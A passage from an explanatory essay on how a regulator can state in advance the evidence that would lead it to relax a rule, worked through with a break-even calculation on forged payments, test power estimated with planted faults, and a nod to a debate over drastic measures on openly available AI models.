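The regulator can answer the sceptic more fully by stating in advance what evidence would count against the shift and lead it to relax the rule. The break-even test can supply these conditions. Among 1,000 companies, the rule costs $4 million a year, so it has to prevent four $1 million losses a year to break even. If banks would have reversed four in five of the forged payments that clerks stop, the clerks need to stop about 20 a year. The regulator could promise to lift the rule if they stop 10 or fewer in the first year. If the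 true average were 20, a count that low would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

That works for forgeries that reach companies one at a time. If one forgery would reach all 1,000 companies on the same day, a year without it is a single trial, and the regulator needs a condition based on tests. Under the formula for a clean test, the test needs a power of about 20 percent to bring q from 1 percent down to the 0.8 percent threshold, and about 74 percent if q starts at 3 percent. Because the required power depends on her starting estimate, she should publish that estimate along with the condition, and have someone measure the test's power with planted faults.

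The conditions for relaxing the rule have to be ones that a safe system could meet. Requiring proof that no shift can happen makes the rule permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who propose drastic measures where they would stop, for example whether they would also ban openly available models or require approval for every release. A sceptic who opposes the $4,000 rule should likewise say how many forged payments in a year would persuade him to accept it.
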